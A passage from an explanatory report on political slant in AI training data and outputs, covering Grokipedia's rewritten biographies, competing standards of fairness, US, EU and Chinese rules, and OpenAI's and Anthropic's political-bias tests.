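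Musk's political interests don't seem to explain the pattern. The average shift was 0.172 for Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races where it spent nothing. The two groups had 27 and 31 politicians, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The classifier can't tell whether an author supports a position or only describes it, so an article that gives more detail about a conservative's policies could seem more conservative without taking sides. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the slope was still about twice as steep among the articles closest in length to their Wikipedia versions. The comparison also can't show which encyclopedia describes the politicians more accurately, or whether a different language model would have stretched the spectrum similarly.

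A developer who checks a rewritten corpus only by averaging the change over many pairs of documents can miss a large change in how it describes one group. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos matched, including those of people outside politics, the average shift was only 0.002, despite the large change in how the encyclopedia describes Republicans. The shift for Republicans was almost the same in November, at 0.125, even though Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia in March.

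### Errors and corrections

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about him. He found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or nearly six per thousand words, although the article was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Only seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors.

A second Grokipedia article merged the journalist with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball before his Pulitzer Prize. A program that compared each statement with its source could miss such a mistake, because each statement may be true of one man or the other.

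Adair's review of his own biography is a demanding test because he knows the subject better than any outside reviewer would, but one biography can't establish an error rate for the whole encyclopedia. He also saw advantages in Grok's approach. It finds details in obscure parts of the web, and he thinks it can add balance to articles that need it, such as Wikipedia's article about him, which contains no criticism of his work.

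Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest corrections for Grok to review. In August 2026, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson reported in Lawfare that these reviews had stopped in April. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes their findings. They examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found none that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. The last approvals on the ChatGPT page were from April 24. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, sold shares to the public in June, users suggested adding this to its page, but their suggestions remained "in review". Reviews resumed in late September, according to Adair.

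Any reader can fix a mistake on Wikipedia, and Koch and Posztos cite research that found less bias in articles with more revisions. Grokipedia's readers had to wait for the company's system to fix one. The public can't see a private training corpus, so only the developer could notice that a rewrite had merged two people into one or left out an important event.

### Would a model trained on Grokipedia inherit its slant?

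Grokipedia could affect other models regardless of what xAI does with its own training data. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count quoted by Koch and Posztos. Those systems had found it through search or learned about it in training, and other developers' web crawls may also collect its articles. xAI doesn't say whether it trains Grok on Grokipedia articles.

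Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media makes it plausible that a model trained on Grokipedia's biographies would describe politicians in more polarised terms. But the experiment's scripted articles consistently favoured one government, whereas the direction of Grokipedia's slant varies from politician to politician.

Researchers could test this directly, because Triedman and Mantzarlis released their copy of Grokipedia. They could train one copy of a small model on Wikipedia's biographies and another on Grokipedia's versions of them, then ask both about the politicians. They would need to match the amount of text, since Grokipedia's articles are much longer. They could also have a different language model rewrite the same Wikipedia articles, to help show whether the stretching comes from Grok and its instructions or is common when language models write biographies.

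## Who decides what counts as accurate and fair?

Whether Grokipedia is more biased than Wikipedia depends on what an unbiased encyclopedia would look like, and judging bias in training data likewise depends on the standard used. People defend at least six standards of accuracy and fairness, which can require opposite changes to the same corpus. Governments have begun to write some of these standards into law.

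### Six standards applied to one claim

Suppose 97% of experts and 50% of the public accept a factual claim. The public is divided into two political camps. The larger camp has 60% of the population, and 70% of its members accept the claim, compared with 20% of the smaller camp's members. A developer's corpus contains 10,000 documents that take a position on the claim, and 6,000 of them accept it. The table shows what the developer would have to delete to meet each standard.

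| Standard | Documents that should accept the claim | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 97% | 3,814 that reject it |
| Equal space for each political camp | 45% | 2,727 that accept it |
| Representation in proportion to population | 50% | 2,000 that accept it |
| The developer's judgement | Whatever the developer thinks right | Up to 6,000 |
| The state's judgement | Perhaps 0% or 100% | 6,000 or 4,000 |
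| Disclosure | 60%, as found | None |

The case for following experts is that they have studied the evidence, so a model that matches them should be right more often. But expert majorities are sometimes wrong, someone has to choose the experts, and no expert can settle how much a country should spend on welfare. Wikipedia's rules come close to a standard of following experts.

People who want balance between political camps point out that a slant is hard for readers to detect, and that one chatbot can reach more voters than any newspaper. The main objection is that this standard can create false balance, because a party could double the space given to a weak claim by adopting that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic apply a version of the standard to their models' answers, but not to their training data.

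A practical argument for representing groups in proportion to their share of the population is that a model may work badly for people who are rare in its data. EU law adopts a related idea for some systems. But the result depends on whether the population is a country, the world or everyone who writes in English. A proportional sample also includes the public's mistakes, and it can leave a small group with too little text for a model to learn from.

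One option is to let developers decide, and Musk's plan for Grok is the bluntest example. Somebody has to make the choice, and users who dislike the result can switch to a competitor. But only a few companies build leading models, and users can't see most of the choices those companies make.

A government can defend setting the standard by arguing that it answers to voters, or that it may choose what it buys like any other customer. The Chinese government goes further and regulates what all public chatbots may learn and say. This gives officials power over claims about themselves, and Waight and colleagues' work on state media suggests that such power can affect models even without rules about AI.

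Ceron and colleagues prefer disclosure because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the right mixture of training data, but it leaves any slant in place.

The standards conflict less when documents attribute claims instead of asserting them. "Nearly all experts accept this, but half the public doubts it" is true whichever standard the reader prefers. Wikipedia has relied on this technique for more than two decades.

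### Wikipedia's rules and the attacks on them

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". They take the proportions from reliable sources, not from opinion polls or their own views. An article on the claim above would therefore treat it as established, while an article on public opinion would report that half the public disagrees.

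This moves the dispute to the choice of sources. Editors discuss publications that come up often and record their ratings in a public list. In recent years they have rated CNN "generally reliable" and Fox News "generally unreliable" on politics and science. Supporters say the list reflects each outlet's record of errors and corrections. Critics say it excludes conservative outlets and then treats what remains as the full range of opinion.

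In September 2025, Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, proposed abolishing its blacklist of sources and allowing competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view. Competing articles would make disagreement visible, but readers would have to decide which one to believe. A month earlier, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had opened an investigation into organised attempts to bias Wikipedia's articles.

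Wikipedia's own leaders and editors also disagree about neutrality. In November 2025, its other co-founder, Jimmy Wales, cited the neutrality policy when he objected that the article on the "Gaza genocide" stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, although governments and others disputed this. Editors who defended the article replied that the same policy gives more weight to scholarship than to governments.

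Even so, an outsider can read the rule, the list of sources and the argument behind each rating, and can try to change them. A developer who used the list to filter a corpus would adopt its judgements without that way to correct them.

### What the US government requires of models it buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

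- Under "truth-seeking", models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

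Both principles concern a model's answers, not its training corpus. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that "intentionally" points to deliberate tuning after pretraining rather than to values a model absorbs from its data (Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*). On that reading, a slant that nobody chose, such as the one Ceron and colleagues found in open corpora, wouldn't break the rule. But the wording isn't limited to one stage of training, so a developer that rewrote its corpus to favour one side would also be acting intentionally.

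The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for decommissioning the model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned this into instructions for agencies in Memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", though a memorandum can't change the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They must ask every vendor for four things:

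- a policy on acceptable uses
- a card that describes the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to send feedback

Only the optional questions cover training in more detail. An agency may ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum requirements without describing what its filters removed. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

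### How agencies have applied the order

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, needed three attempts to put the principles into a contract clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. That draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft removed the words "make commercial efforts to", so contractors had to ensure compliance.

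Companies objected that they couldn't promise a model would be neutral, especially when they resell or host one that somebody else trained. One industry coalition wrote that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers government contracts for chatbots and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It drops the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).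 They have seven days to report any material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could still call any content they disliked "ideological" (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

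The order hasn't changed, and the Pentagon has stayed closer to its wording. In a memo of October 20, its head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and supplied templates for enforcing both principles. Military buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to two agencies may therefore have to meet two versions of the standard.

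### When the truth looks partisan

Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether American employers discriminate against black applicants. In many experiments, researchers have sent employers matched applications, and on average those with distinctively black names got fewer replies. Under the truth-seeking principle, the model should therefore report discrimination. But the order's opening section lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI, and the neutrality principle gives DEI as its one example of a dogma, so an official could object to an accurate answer.

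The order partly avoids the conflict because it forbids manipulating answers, and reporting a research finding isn't manipulation. But it doesn't specify which principle prevails, or who decides whether a claim is fact or dogma. In practice, the agency that holds the contract makes that decision first.

The two principles can also conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness tended to lean left. Using such data to satisfy the first principle might therefore make a model do worse on a test of the second.

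Critics expect officials to resolve such conflicts in the administration's favour. *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that companies might make chatbots refuse questions about climate change, treat executive orders as authoritative, or train models on text that denies climate science. Because companies build many products on one model, the public would get the altered answers too. The Center acknowledged at the time that it was too early to know how companies would respond. They might only change how they describe their models.

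GovExec (2025) reported another apparent inconsistency. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in the same month as the order, recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks. Removing misinformation from a list of risks seems to conflict with truth-seeking, unless one believes, roughly as the administration does, that earlier officials used the word against lawful opinions.

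A commentary in Tech Policy Press called truth-seeking and freedom from ideology "two impossible demands". Rozenshtein disagrees in part. He calls complete neutrality a fantasy, because every choice of data and feedback builds in values. But he distinguishes this "strong" neutrality from a "weak" kind, in which a model avoids taking firm, unrequested positions on contested questions unless it makes clear that it is doing so. He argues that a government can reasonably want the weak kind, just as people can tell an open-minded adviser from an activist.

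He also thinks the order is probably constitutional, because it works like a specification for a product the government buys, and a developer can tune a separate version for the government. The Brennan Center sees a risk to free speech if officials threaten contracts over answers they find offensive. These positions are compatible, because a lawful rule can still be enforced unlawfully. Weak neutrality helps with opinions but doesn't resolve the discrimination example, where the user asked a factual question and people disagree about whether the answer is a fact.

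### Laws that reach the training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates training data more directly, but only for systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Representativeness refers to the people on whom the system will be used, so the article doesn't require a general chatbot's corpus to match any population or balance political parties.

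These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Article 53 imposes another duty. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. In the official template, developers list the largest datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Outsiders could use that list to repeat one of Ceron and colleagues' checks, which compared the news outlets in a corpus with ratings of their politics. The list wouldn't show which pages a filter deleted or what a rewriting model changed. A developer can also choose to reveal very little,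 as SpaceXAI did when it left the field on data processing blank in its summary for Grok.

China regulates both the data used to train public chatbots and the answers they give. Regulations in force since August 2023 require providers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Providers must also prevent discrimination, uphold "core socialist values" and exclude banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must sample each data source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must then check at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

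Such a check can find a source full of banned content, but it is a poor test of truth. The check allows up to 160 of the 4,000 items to fail. In the *Nature Medicine* experiment, medical misinformation harmed models when it made up one in 100,000 training tokens. If it made up the same share of documents, about one in 25 samples of 4,000 documents would contain any.

| Rule | Training data | Outputs | Status in December 2026 |
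|---|---|---|---|
| US order and memorandum | Only optional questions to vendors | Yes, for models that agencies buy | In force |
| EU Article 10 | Quality and bias checks for high-risk systems | No, though other articles set accuracy duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU Article 53 summary | Description only | No | In force for new models |
| Chinese rules | Checks on content and sources | Yes, for public services | In force |

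None of these rules requires training data to contain equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text. China's rules come closest to prescribing a political result, but they do so by excluding some views rather than balancing them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure fairness

Companies have mostly defined political fairness by what their models answer. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another language model then looks for five faults in the answers:

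- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question that has several
- refusing to discuss a political subject without good reason

GPT-5 stayed close to neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias mainly on emotional ones. The Decoder reports that strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap seemed smaller than in earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but that figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles politics.

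The journalist Benj Edwards argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) that the company's talk of objectivity doesn't match what it measures. The five faults it measures mostly concern the manner of an answer, so an answer could avoid them all and still contain a false statistic.

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025. It gives a model the same task on 150 topics from two opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model compares the two answers. The pair fails if one is a detailed argument and the other is a few reluctant lines. Anthropic also counts how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

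Grok 4's high score doesn't contradict the studies that found a political slant in Grok. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one when a user asks a neutral question.

Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, which could favour answers written in Claude's style, so it had GPT-5 regrade answers to 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that never did the task. Even this narrow definition of fairness therefore leaves room for judgement. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

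Paired tests work best on questions of value. On a claim that 97% of experts accept, a model that argued equally well for both sides would pass a paired test, but a user might conclude that the evidence was evenly split. To avoid this, Anthropic's guidance asks Claude to be factually accurate throughout and to offer several perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Anthropic must still decide when a consensus exists.

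A month after Anthropic published its method, OMB's memorandum listed paired prompts on political topics as an example of the bias tests that federal agencies may ask vendors to disclose. Vendors can score well on these tests without changing the pretraining data, so they have more reason to adjust post-training.

### Is documentation a better goal than neutrality?

Ceron and colleagues measured an imbalance in training data but don't recommend removing it. They argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including defences of Nazism and could violate constitutions or human rights. They write that the important thing is for the composition of the data to be "documented and legible", so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source and audit it. They suggest that policymakers require developers to explain particular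 choices in curating the data.

The argument about Nazism rules out only the most extreme kind of balance. A developer could exclude Nazi material and still try to treat a country's mainstream parties evenly, much as Rozenshtein's weak neutrality remains possible even though strong neutrality does not. Developers can aim for balance without fully achieving it, just as they try to make a corpus accurate even though it can't be free of errors.

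Documenting training data also requires choosing a standard. Someone has to define "left" before reporting how many documents lean left, so developers in two countries could document the same corpus and get different results.

A more serious problem is that even a complete record of the corpus wouldn't show how much of a model's behaviour comes from the corpus and how much from post-training. Researchers would need a retraining experiment to separate the two.

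But outside researchers can't run that experiment, or audit a filter, unless developers publish the details. Researchers, regulators and large buyers would use this documentation more than ordinary people choosing a chatbot would.

Developers have reasons to resist disclosure. A full list of sources could help competitors and invite copyright claims, and Ceron and colleagues warn that knowing how to shift a model's politics could help propagandists. A developer could limit these risks by publishing totals and giving approved auditors access to samples. Auditing filtering or rewriting would require records of what each filter removed, by source and subject, and of which model rewrote which documents under what instructions. Neither the EU's summary nor the US memorandum's minimum requires records this detailed.
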